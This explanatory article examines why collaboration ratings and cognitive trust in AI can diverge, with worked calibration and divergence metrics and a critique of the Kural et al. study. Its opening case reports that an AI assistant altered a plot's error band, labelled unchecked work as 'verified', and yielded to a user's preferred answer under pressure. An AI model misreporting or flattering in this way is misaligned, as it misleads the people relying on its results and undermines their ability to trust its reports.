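# Why people may rate an AI system as a good collaborator while distrusting its judgements

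## What collaboration ratings and cognitive trust are

A collaboration rating measures how willing people say they are to work with an artificial intelligence (AI) system on a task. Cognitive trust is their belief that the system is competent and reliable enough for them to depend on its judgements. The two can differ, even though few people seek out a partner whose judgement they doubt. In *Quantifying Divergence for Human-AI Collaboration and Cognitive Trust* (preprint 2023, final version 2025), Kural, Gebeşçe and colleagues found that people tended to prefer collaborating with the model most like themselves but did not trust it to the same degree.

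A case from physics shows how someone can value working with an AI system while distrusting its judgements. In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a professor at Harvard, set out to write a paper in quantum field theory by giving only written instructions to Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's language model. In *Vibe physics*, an essay from March 2026, he says the work took two weeks instead of the one to two years he and a graduate student would have needed. He also concluded that he would have to "check every step myself". When he asked for a plot with an uncertainty band built from three sources of error, Claude dropped one because it looked too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. It described work it had not checked as "verified". The formula the whole paper depended on was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without modifying it. Schwartz still concluded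 that "There is no going back", and by March he was doing all of his research with language models.

The model in this story is now old, and Schwartz's particular complaints may not hold for current systems. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90% of a set of unpublished physics problems, each of which takes a leading physicist about a day. Schwartz remained willing to collaborate. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how he went on to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, around problems that suit Claude. Claude found links from these calculations to ecology, population genetics and other fields. Many of the links were correct but of little scientific interest, and he brought in experts from those fields to steer the work and judge what was worth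 answering.

### Willingness, trust and reliance in one case

A collaboration rating is a person's stated willingness to work with a system on a task. Kural and colleagues asked, "Would you collaborate with this agent to accomplish the task?" and offered five answers from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Schwartz wasn't asked this question, but judging by his essay, he would almost certainly have answered "definitely yes".

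The same study measured cognitive trust by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted the agent "to make rational decisions". Schwartz's answer would presumably have depended on the decision. He rated Claude highly at basic algebra, writing code and fitting curves, but very poorly at deciding whether a result was finished. A single score doesn't show such differences, because someone who answers 3 may moderately trust everything the system does, or fully trust half of it and not trust the rest at all.

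Affective trust rests on felt care, warmth or closeness. Schwartz's account shows little sign of it, though he found Claude tireless, uncomplaining and "eager to please", and another user might have warmed to that. This eagerness also made Claude less reliable: when he pressed it hard on a point, it would after a while give him the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it was justified. The same trait can therefore invite affective trust and give a good reason to withhold cognitive trust. A pocket calculator is the opposite case, since people rely completely on its results but feel nothing for it.

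Reliance is what a person does with a system's output, such as accepting or overriding it, as opposed to what the person says about the system. Schwartz relied on Claude for every calculation in the paper, but not on its assurance that the calculations were right. His reliance also did not always match his trust. He already distrusted Claude's checking when he missed a wrong formula because it looked natural, so for a time he was relying on something he had resolved not to take on trust. Later he relied on Claude less for a reason other than lost trust. He went back to writing the text of his papers himself because, he said, he enjoys writing and it helps him think.

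Reliance also changes over time. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, describe a software developer who accepts an assistant's suggestions quickly at first, grows cautious after some wrong ones, and supervises it less closely again once it has done well for a while. In their reading of the research on human teams, perceived competence is the main factor in whether people delegate a task or accept a partner's output. That gives some reason to expect cognitive trust and reliance to be linked, but it doesn't justify using one as a measure of the other.

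### Where the cognitive and affective split comes from

The distinction, which researchers now apply to AI systems, comes from sociology. In *Trust as a Social Reality*, Lewis and Weigert (1985) described trust as a single experience with cognitive, emotional and behavioural sides. On the cognitive side, people choose whom to trust, and in which respects, based on what they consider "good reasons". These reasons are never quite sufficient, so people who trust go beyond what the evidence warrants and stop asking for more. The emotional side is a bond between the parties, which is why betrayal causes outrage as well as disappointment. The behavioural side is acting as if another's uncertain conduct were certain, when one stands to lose if it is not.

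Lewis and Weigert used "cognitive trust" for relationships in which reasons predominate and "emotional trust" for those in which feeling does, and they supposed that contrary evidence would damage trust less where feeling was strong. They did not think the two kinds could be cleanly separated, and argued that cognitive trust without any feeling would be prediction or calculated risk. By that standard, much of what people report when asked whether they trust a language model's decisions may be prediction rather than trust.

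Ten years later, McAllister (1995) made the distinction measurable in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*. He asked 194 managers and professionals to describe particular colleagues. Cognition-based trust rests on beliefs about a colleague's reliability and dependability, and affect-based trust rests on reciprocated care and concern. He had planned to treat close monitoring of a colleague as a consequence of low cognition-based trust, but he could not separate the two statistically and dropped monitoring from the analysis. If that carries over to AI, a person who checks every step has low cognitive trust almost by definition, even if they praise the AI's work as Schwartz praised Claude's algebra.

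McAllister also asked some participants to name colleagues they worked with best and colleagues they worked with less well. These participants reported more trust of both kinds in the first group. Working well together and trusting each other therefore tend to go together among people, and the claim that they don't when the partner is an AI system needs evidence.

Ella Glikson and Anita Williams Woolley applied this distinction to AI in *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 review of about twenty years of empirical research. They connected cognitive trust with features such as a system's reliability and transparency, and emotional trust with anthropomorphism, the presentation of a system as humanlike. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) similarly defines cognitive trust as a rational evaluation of ability, reliability and transparency, and affective trust as trust that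 arises from warmth, empathy and emotional bonds. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) also reports affective trust and competence trust as separate dimensions in a questionnaire. McAllister's affect-based trust required mutual care, but the version for AI depends only on what the person feels.

In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, a paper on human-robot interaction, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) define cognitive trust as the belief that a robot is reliable and can perform tasks accurately. They also point to evidence that attentive behaviour, which one would expect to produce affective trust, can raise cognitive trust too, so the two can overlap.

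*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) distinguishes trusting a partner from merely working with one. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. This willingness may or may not lead the person to take a risk. The paper also notes that "you can cooperate with someone who you don't really trust". Cooperation requires no trust when little is at stake, when some outside control would punish bad conduct, or when the other party's motives happen to coincide with one's own.

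Schwartz fits this account fairly well. He deliberately chose a calculation he was confident he could do himself, so he could check everything, and he did. His name was on the paper and he took full responsibility for it, so an error would have hurt him, but checking kept that risk small. By Mayer and colleagues' definition, he trusted very little while collaborating a great deal, and the two are compatible. Their definition is awkward to apply here because it concerns parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. People may or may not perceive a language model that way, and they can answer a question about "rational decisions" without considering whether they do.

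### Accuracy, confidence, calibration and discrimination

Cognitive trust is a belief about a system, and the belief may be right or wrong. To say which, one needs measures of the system itself. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct. Confidence is the probability that it assigns to an answer's being correct. (Writers on trust sometimes use "confidence" for a person's unreflecting expectation that things will go as usual, which is a different thing.)

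Collaboration ratings and cognitive trust can differ sharply on a single answer. In *The QMA Singularity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5 about a step of a proof and getting an answer that was "confident, plausible-looking, and (I could tell) wrong". He explained the mistake to the model and kept working with it. But one confident error proves little about a system, because a model should be wrong one time in ten when it is 90% sure. Such errors count against the model only if they happen more often than its confidence implies.

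Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. It is perfect when, for every confidence level p, a share p of the answers given at that level is correct. If a system gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 70 are correct, its accuracy is 70% and it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Real systems spread their confidence over many values, so researchers summarise the mismatch as expected calibration error, a measure that *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) credits to Naeini and colleagues in 2015. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

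$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here N is the total number of answers, M is the number of bins, and n_m is the number of answers in bin m. In the example, every answer falls into one bin, so the error is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20.

If the same system now attaches 70% confidence to every answer, its expected calibration error drops to zero, although its answers are no better. Its confidence also gives no clue to which answers are wrong, because the 30 wrong answers carry the same figure as the 70 right ones. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on the confidence of language models, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both give this as the reason for not reporting calibration error alone.

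The system lacks discrimination, also called metacognitive sensitivity, which is the degree to which confidence is higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). This is the share of all possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. The example has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs, all of them ties, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

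The table compares four systems that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and differ only in how they assign confidence. Each distinct confidence level forms its own bin. The last column gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.

| Confidence assigned | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score |
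|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% on every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 60 answers, 54 of them correct; 40% on the other 40, 16 of them correct | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 99% on the 70 correct answers; 95% on the 30 wrong ones | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

A user with time to check 40 answers would do best to ignore calibration and look at the AUC. If the system splits its confidence between 90% and 40%, the user checks the 40 doubtful answers and catches 24 of the 30 mistakes. If it gives every answer 70%, checking 40 at random catches 12 mistakes on average. The system in the last row ranks its answers perfectly, and a user who knew this could find every error, but someone who simply read "95%" would accept all 30 wrong answers. Claude's "verified" label was undiscriminating, like the uniform 70%. It appeared both on work the model had checked and on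 work it had not, so Schwartz could not use it to decide what to check and had to check everything.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that expected calibration error depends on the number of bins, and that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low error when a system is nearly always right. For example, suppose a system is right on 40 of the 50 answers to which it gives 60% confidence, but on only 30 of the 50 to which it gives 80%. If all the answers go in one bin, the errors cancel and the calibration error is zero. If each confidence level has its own bin, the calibration error is 0.20. The AUC is 0.38 in both cases, which is worse than guessing.

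A system can therefore be accurate, confident, calibrated or discriminating in almost any combination, and any of these features might affect whether a person chooses to work with it or believe it. The collaboration rating and cognitive trust may be separate attitudes, or they may be two measures of the same opinion. They may also depend on different features of the system, with willingness to collaborate depending on whether the person and the system are confident about the same answers, and cognitive trust on whether the system is accurate and free of overconfidence.

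## How to measure whether a person and a model share the same confidence

Testing whether people prefer to work with systems that share their confidence requires a measure of how close a person's confidence is to a model's. Kural and colleagues compared the probabilities that the person and the model each gave to every possible answer. Counting how often the two choose the same answer would miss differences in confidence, because a person who is 51% sure and a model that is 99% sure of the same answer would count as agreeing completely.

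### Soft labels

The participants worked on textual entailment, a task in which one reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Suppose the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second says that a woman is listening to music. She probably is, but the headphones might be silent. A hard label is a single answer, such as "neutral". A soft label gives a probability for each answer, such as 90% neutral, 5% entailment and 5% contradiction.

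The headphones item comes from ChaosNLI, a dataset for which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 judgements on each of 4,645 items. For the headphones item, 93 people chose neutral and 7 chose entailment. People split evenly between entailment and neutral on another item, about whether a person gliding under a parachute is falling to safety.

Vote shares are soft labels too, but they describe a crowd rather than a single person. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) gives the example of a group in which everyone is 51% sure of one answer and 49% sure of another. If each person may name only one answer, they all name the first, and the crowd's soft label gives it 100% even though each person is only 51% sure.

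Conversely, a model can match the pooled soft label exactly but be far from every individual. This would happen if half of a group were 90% sure of neutral, the other half were 90% sure of entailment, and the model gave each of these answers 47.5%. When Kural and colleagues pooled their participants instead of averaging each person's distance from the model, two of their models swapped ranks on one measure.

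Researchers have to ask for probabilities to find out how sure a single person is. Collins and colleagues showed people small, ambiguous images and asked them for the most likely category and its probability, an optional second category and its probability, and any categories they considered impossible. If someone answered "truck, 70%" and "automobile, 20%", the researchers could spread the remaining 10% over the categories the person had not ruled out.

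Kural and colleagues showed participants the soft labels of several models and asked them to pick the one closest to their own view. The question is easy to answer, but it limits what people can express. If someone is 70% sure and the nearest option is 90%, the data will show 90%.

Measuring confidence may also change it. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people made income predictions alone, then with an AI, then alone again. Their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and the effect persisted after they stopped working with the AI. It is therefore safer to record a person's soft label before showing them the model's.

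Getting a soft label from a language model is simpler, since the model already computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poses each item as a multiple-choice question, takes the probabilities of the options at the first token of the answer, and rescales them to sum to one. For example, if the three options have probabilities of 56%, 16% and 8%, and irrelevant tokens have the other 20%, dividing the options' probabilities by 0.80 gives a soft label of 70%, 20% and 10%.

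### The three measures

Let P(x) be the probability that the person gives to answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the model gives to it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two, and it has a direction. Forward KL, which Kural and colleagues write as alpha-KL, is

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Inverse KL, their beta-KL, exchanges P and Q:

$$D(Q\|P)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

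Forward KL weights each answer by the person's probability, so it is large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that the person takes seriously. This happens when the model is very confident and the person is uncertain. Inverse KL weights each answer by the model's probability, so it is large when the model gives substantial probability to an answer that the person nearly rules out. This happens when the model is uncertain and the person is confident, or when the two favour different answers.

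Forward and inverse KL are both zero exactly when the soft labels are identical. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) and others prefer different distances for some purposes, but the two KL measures show the direction of a mismatch, which a symmetric distance cannot. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, illustrate the contrast with a target of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), but they wrongly say that inverse KL is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the first answer. Inverse KL is then ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51, while a perfect match would give zero. The two measures do still differ for this model, because forward KL is infinite when the model gives no probability to answers that the target allows, as it does here for two of them.

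The Jensen-Shannon distance compares each soft label with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P\|M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\|M)}$$

The Jensen-Shannon distance penalises any difference between the soft labels, whichever party is surer. It is never infinite, because M, the average of the two parties' soft labels, gives some probability to every answer that either party considers possible. Nie and colleagues chose it as their main measure because it is symmetric and has an upper limit, and they cite *A new metric for probability distributions* (Endres and Schindelin, 2003) for the mathematics. Kural and colleagues used it to match each participant with a model.

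Published values are easy to misread because "JSD" can stand for either this distance or its square, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Nie and colleagues report the distance, while Chen and colleagues report the divergence. Values also depend on the base of the logarithm, which users of the scientific software library SciPy can choose. The distance has a maximum of 1 with base 2 and about 0.83 with natural logarithms, which all the examples here use.

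### A worked example

Suppose a person is sure that the headphones item is neutral, with a soft label of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for neutral, entailment and contradiction. The model also gives neutral the highest probability, but with much less confidence, at (0.40, 0.30, 0.30).

For forward KL, neutral contributes 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.40) = 0.730 and each of the other two answers contributes 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30) = −0.090, for a total of about 0.55. For inverse KL, neutral contributes 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.90) = −0.324 and the other two together contribute 0.60 × ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.075, for a total of about 0.75. Inverse KL is higher because the model assigns 60% of its probability to two answers to which the person assigns only 10%.

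The Jensen-Shannon distance compares each soft label with the average of the two, which is (0.65, 0.175, 0.175). The person's divergence from this average is 0.168 and the model's is 0.129. The mean of these divergences is 0.148, and the distance is its square root, about 0.39.

The table gives this pair and four others.

| Person | Model | Forward KL | Inverse KL | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
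| Sure (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | Hesitant (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Hesitant (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | Sure (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Hesitant (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | Very sure (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.68 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Hesitant (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | Almost certain (0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001) | 4.44 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Sure (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | Sure of another answer (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 2.46 | 2.46 | 0.68 |

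Swapping the person's and the model's soft labels also swaps the two KL values but leaves the Jensen-Shannon distance unchanged. If the model then goes from sure to very sure, forward KL rises from 0.75 to 1.68.

Inverse KL also rises, to 0.81, above the 0.75 for the hesitant model in the first row. Kural and colleagues associate high inverse KL mainly with a model that is less confident than the person, but here it is high because the model is too confident. In the first four rows, where both parties favour the same answer, forward KL exceeds inverse KL when the model is surer than the person and falls below it when the person is surer. In the last row, the person and the model are equally sure of different answers, and both values are high.

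Forward KL is also very sensitive to tiny probabilities. Raising the model's confidence from 98% to 99.98% increases it from 1.68 to 4.44, although the Jensen-Shannon distance hardly changes. The instructions to Kural and colleagues' participants used two decimals. In that format, 99.98% would appear as 1.00, so a person could not tell it from complete certainty. A few such items can dominate a model's average forward KL, so the average may reflect differences that no participant could see.

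Shared confidence, as Kural and colleagues use the idea, requires a person and a model to agree on the answer as well as be similarly uncertain. Some researchers compare only the uncertainty, for example by using entropy, which measures how evenly a soft label spreads its probability. That comparison would count the last row as a perfect match. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that several measures of model uncertainty tracked human uncertainty closely even though the models did not share people's preferred answers.

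Two parties can have a low KL value even when neither is confident. If both give a probability of one third to each of three answers, all three measures are zero. To find out whether they share high confidence, one also has to look at the soft labels.

### Two parties can be close and both wrong

None of the formulas includes the correct answer. If a person and a model both give 95% to entailment on the headphones item and divide the rest in the same way, every measure is zero, whether they are right or wrong. They are both wrong according to the 100 votes in ChaosNLI, but both right according to the item's original five votes, three of which were for entailment.

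The headphones item is not unusual. Nie and colleagues took items from an older dataset on which only three of five people had agreed and collected 100 votes per item. The majority answer changed on a quarter of them. The "correct" answer in this task is the one most people chose, so even accuracy measures closeness to humans, but only to their most common answer, which may be far from a given participant's view.

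Accuracy and closeness to human soft labels can also move in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues measured seven open-weight models before and after they reasoned through each item at length. On one set of entailment items, a Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4%, while its average Jensen-Shannon divergence from human soft labels improved from 0.093 to 0.080. On the other two sets, both measures improved for the same model.

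Nie and colleagues found no apparent link between the accuracy of 2020 models and their closeness to human soft labels. *Lost in Inference* (2024) contradicts that finding, reporting that larger language models come closer to these labels than smaller ones. Better models may therefore tend to be closer to people, but closeness alone does not show that a particular model is accurate.

### Surer than the person, or surer than its record warrants

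Kural and colleagues describe a model with high forward KL as "overconfident". Forward KL compares the model's confidence with the person's, whereas calibration compares confidence with the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a model gives 98% to its answer on each of 100 items and is right on 98 of them, while a person gives each of the same answers only 40%. Forward KL is 1.68 on every item, as in the table, even though the model's calibration error is zero and the person is underconfident.

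Now suppose the person and the model give identical soft labels, each putting 90% on the same answer for every item, and are right on 60 of 100 items. Forward KL is zero, but both are overconfident by 30 percentage points. Someone who saw only the KL values would worry about the wrong model. The KL measures need no answer key and work on a single item, but measuring calibration requires a record of many answers and their outcomes.

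Reducing a model's calibration error may do little to bring its confidence closer to people's. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence without changing its chosen answers, to the model RoBERTa. Its calibration error on ChaosNLI items fell from 0.14 to 0.03. The average distance between its probabilities and the proportions of people who chose each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

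Baan and colleagues also tested a hypothetical model that reproduces the human vote shares perfectly. Its top answer is always the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence averages only about 75% because people disagree. Its calibration error is therefore 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's. They conclude that where people disagree, a model should match human uncertainty, and they call this "calibration" as well. Their argument is persuasive for items with no single right answer, but it doesn't apply to questions of fact, on which a crowd can be evenly split and half of it wrong.

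Another reason to keep the two comparisons separate is that people can be less well calibrated than models on factual questions. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) compared 30 open-weight models with older adults on multiple-choice general knowledge questions. Model uncertainty had a weak to moderate positive correlation with human uncertainty. Every model had a calibration error of roughly 0.1 or less on at least one measure of its uncertainty, compared with 0.21 to 0.23 for the people.

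That comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers calculated the human error question by question but grouped the models' answers into bins, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. They also inferred people's confidence from response times and from how much the group disagreed, rather than by asking people how sure they were. Still, a model that gave the same answers as a badly calibrated person, with the same confidence, would have the same calibration error, however close the two looked on all three measures.

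## The 100-person study in which the two ratings diverged

Kural and colleagues used these measures to study whether people want to work with the model most like them and whether they trust it. On average, the 100 participants rated their willingness to work with it 3.88 out of 5 and their trust in its decisions 3.34. The model with the highest collaboration rating also had the lowest trust rating, but only six people rated it.

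### How the study worked

The participants chose among the outputs of five models, all now obsolete. RoBERTa, from 2019, and Enhanced LSTM, from 2016, were neural networks the researchers had trained on textual entailment. Davinci was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a general-purpose language model they used without extra training. The other two were a simple classifier that used only word frequencies (tf-idf) and a program that assigned probabilities at random. OpenAI shut down Davinci on 4 January 2024, three weeks after Kural and colleagues posted their preprint, as scheduled in *GPT-4 API general availability*.

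The researchers asked Davinci whether one could infer the second sentence, with "yes", "no" and "maybe" as the options. They counted "no" as contradiction. But "no" is also a sensible reply when the second sentence is uncertain, so some of Davinci's confident errors may come from the wording of the question.

The sentence pairs came from SNLI, a dataset in which five people had labelled each pair. The researchers started with 90 pairs on which four of the five had agreed. They dropped 43 on which at least two models gave the same answer with more than 95% confidence, then added seven that the models got right and the pooled human answers got wrong. These counts give 54 pairs, but participants saw 50. The selection made the models look less accurate than they were. Accuracy fell from 84% on the original pairs to 72% on the selected ones for both RoBERTa and LSTM, and from 59% to 42% for Davinci.

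The researchers hired the participants, college-educated people with good English, through the online platform Prolific. They cut an initial 159 people to 100 and excluded anyone who got fewer than 60% of the answers right.

After instructions and ten practice questions, each participant worked through the 50 pairs. For each pair, they saw the five models' soft labels in shuffled order, without the models' names, and picked the one closest to their own view. The researchers treated the chosen soft label as the participant's own and calculated its Jensen-Shannon distance from every model's soft label. They then added up each model's distances over all the pairs and called the model with the smallest total the participant's aligned model.

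Participants then saw a page with a heading such as "Your most similar agent is agent-3!" It listed the questions that the participant and the agent had both got right, both got wrong, or disagreed on, with only one of them right. Afterwards, participants said whether they would collaborate with the agent, from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", and rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted it "to make rational decisions".

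### The ratings and the researchers' explanation

RoBERTa was the aligned model for 60 participants, LSTM for 34 and Davinci for six. In each column of the table, "people" means only the participants aligned with that column's model.

| | RoBERTa | LSTM | Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 60 | 34 | 6 |
| Collaboration rating | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Cognitive trust | 3.36 | 3.41 | 2.66 |
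| Forward KL | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Inverse KL | 1.21 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Model's accuracy | 72% | 72% | 42% |
| People's accuracy | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| Model's average confidence | 80% | 83% | 94% |
| People's average confidence | 86% | 84% | 91% |
| Same answer | 71% | 69% | 64% |
| Same soft label | 25% | 39% | 53% |

Kural and colleagues explain the collaboration ratings with inverse KL, which is high when the person is confident and the model is not. Davinci had the lowest inverse KL and the highest collaboration rating, and both Davinci and its users were very confident. The researchers conclude that people want to work with a model that gives the same answer they would, with the same confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

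The researchers explain trust mainly by forward KL, which is high when the model is sure and the person is not. It was highest for Davinci, which was also much less accurate than its users. The researchers think that seeing these differences on the review page damaged people's trust. They also think the Jensen-Shannon distance, which also reflects the opposite mismatch, may be the best single indicator of trust, but say they would need to test more models to confirm this.

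### Did people prefer the models most like them?

According to the paper's abstract, people "tend to collaborate with their most similar models". The evidence is that participants gave those models an average rating of 3.88. But each participant rated only one model, so they might have rated any model that seemed reasonably competent just as highly.

If anything, the differences between the groups suggest that people are less willing to collaborate with a model that is more similar to them. LSTM was closest to its users by Jensen-Shannon distance and had the lowest collaboration rating, while Davinci was farthest and had the highest. The comparison is weak, because different people rated each model and the distances are within 0.04 of each other, but it does not support the claim that similarity makes people more willing to collaborate.

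The review page described the agent as the one most similar to them just before asking people whether they would work with it. That description may also have led some people to answer favourably, whatever they thought of the agent's choices.

No participant was closest to the random program or the tf-idf classifier, and the researchers take this as a sign that their distance measure works. But these models were right on only 26% and 28% of the questions, so anyone who usually picked their outputs would have scored below 60% and been excluded. The same cutoff would have excluded anyone who always picked Davinci's output, since that person would have scored 42%. The six people in Davinci's group therefore often agreed with it but were right much more often than it was.

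### Davinci's six users

Six whole-number ratings can average 4.17 but not 4.1, so the researchers evidently cut off the extra decimals. The six collaboration ratings must have added up to 25, and the six trust ratings to 16. These totals differ by nine points, so at least one person rated collaboration two or more points above trust. The totals don't show how many people rated the two differently.

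If one of the six had rated collaboration one point lower, the group's mean would have dropped by 0.17. Two such changes would have put Davinci behind RoBERTa. The low trust rating is less sensitive to such changes, because Davinci would have needed five more points to pass RoBERTa.

Even so, the divergence could be due to chance. If people's ratings vary with a standard deviation of one point, the 0.7-point difference in trust between Davinci's six users and RoBERTa's 60 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.85 points in either direction. The difference in collaboration ratings is less than 0.3 points, which is also within that margin. Kural and colleagues report no significance test for either difference.

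### Other explanations for the pattern

Inverse KL doesn't account for the other two collaboration ratings. RoBERTa and LSTM had almost the same inverse KL, but RoBERTa's users were 0.2 points more willing to work with their model. That gap is nearly as large as the one between RoBERTa and Davinci, which the researchers attribute to inverse KL. Forward KL has a similar problem with the trust ratings. It was lower for RoBERTa than for LSTM, but users trusted LSTM slightly more.

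The Jensen-Shannon distance puts the three models in the right order for trust, but an unrelated measure would do so one time in six, because there are only six possible orders. The researchers compared three measures with two ratings, so chance alone would produce one match on average across the six comparisons, which is the number they found.

Davinci was also the least accurate model and the most confident. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 52 percentage points, compared with 8 for RoBERTa and 11 for LSTM. Any of these features could have lowered trust, whether or not Davinci's confidence differed from the users'.

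Accuracy alone would be enough to explain why users distrusted Davinci's judgements, even if they never compared confidence levels. On average, Davinci's users got 33 of the 50 questions right and Davinci got 21. Users and Davinci chose the same answer on 32 questions, so the users were right and Davinci wrong on 12 to 15 questions, and the reverse happened on no more than three. The review page showed users this. RoBERTa's and LSTM's users saw that their model had got one or two more questions right than they had.

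The high collaboration rating may also reflect who used Davinci. Participants' own choices determined their group, and Davinci's six users were the most confident people in the study, averaging 91% confidence and overconfident by 25 points. People who readily commit to an answer may also be quick to choose "definitely yes" on a survey, whichever model they are rating.

Davinci's low inverse KL is less telling than it looks because it depends on how often users picked the aligned model's own soft label, which made the distance for that question zero. Davinci's users did this on 53% of the questions. RoBERTa's users did it on 25%, little more than the 20% expected from picking randomly among five options. On the questions where people picked a different soft label, the average inverse KL was about 2.1 for Davinci, 2.0 for LSTM and 1.6 for RoBERTa, so Davinci's users were further from their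 model than RoBERTa's users were from theirs.

### What the picks say about people's confidence

Because participants could express confidence only by picking a model's output, the study may have partly measured their preference for confident answers rather than their own confidence. When several models gave the same answer with different probabilities, 67% of the participants picked the most confident version in 97% of cases. They may have been that sure themselves, or a figure such as 0.98 may have looked more like a proper answer than 0.70. The outputs may also have changed how sure participants felt, since Li and colleagues found that people's confidence moves towards the confidence an AI system displays.

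Participants chose less confident outputs more often on questions they tended to get wrong, with a correlation of −0.41 between accuracy on a question and the number of such choices. This suggests that their choices partly reflected real doubt, not only taste.

In an appendix, Kural and colleagues compare two ways of measuring how far each model was from all 100 participants. The first is to calculate every individual's distance from the model and take the average. The second is to count how many people chose each answer, treat the shares as one soft label, and calculate a single distance from that. The results for inverse KL were:

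| | Average over individuals | Pooled answers |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.23 | 0.47 |
| LSTM | 1.48 | 0.64 |
| Davinci | 1.33 | 1.06 |

LSTM is farthest from people by the first method, and Davinci is farthest by the second. Pooling lowers all three values because a confident individual gives almost no probability to the answers they reject, while the pooled label gives some to any answer that someone chose. It lowers Davinci's value least, probably because Davinci often gave a high probability to an answer that few people chose.

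The choice of method matters because many datasets contain only pooled votes. A developer who used such data to predict collaboration from inverse KL would expect Davinci to do worst. Neither method ranks Davinci first, and it had the lowest inverse KL only when the researchers compared each model with its own users.

Pooling also made the participants look more accurate. The most common answer was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 70% for the average participant.

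### How closely the two ratings go together

Kural and colleagues found a correlation of 0.3 between 98 people's trust in their model and their willingness to work with it. People who trusted their model more tended to be more willing to work with it, but one rating accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other. This correlation is the most useful figure for the claim that willingness and trust are separate, because it draws on nearly the whole sample and doesn't depend on which model people rated or on comparing the average scores.

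With 98 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.11 to 0.47. The two ratings are therefore probably related, but the relationship could be anywhere from almost negligible to fairly substantial.

The researchers removed two people as outliers, but they don't report their criterion or the correlation with those people included. An outlier on two five-point questions might be someone who answered 5 for collaboration and 1 for trust, which is the pattern under study. If both ratings had a standard deviation of one point, including two such people would lower the correlation to about 0.23, while including two people who answered 1 to both questions would raise it to about 0.38.

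A low correlation can also come from imprecise questions. If someone answers "probably yes" today and "neutral" tomorrow without having changed their mind, the difference is noise. Noise in either rating makes the two look less related than they are. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* (2024) shows this with real test results. Its researchers repeatedly cut down the data from pairs of tasks to make the scores less reliable, and the average correlation fell.

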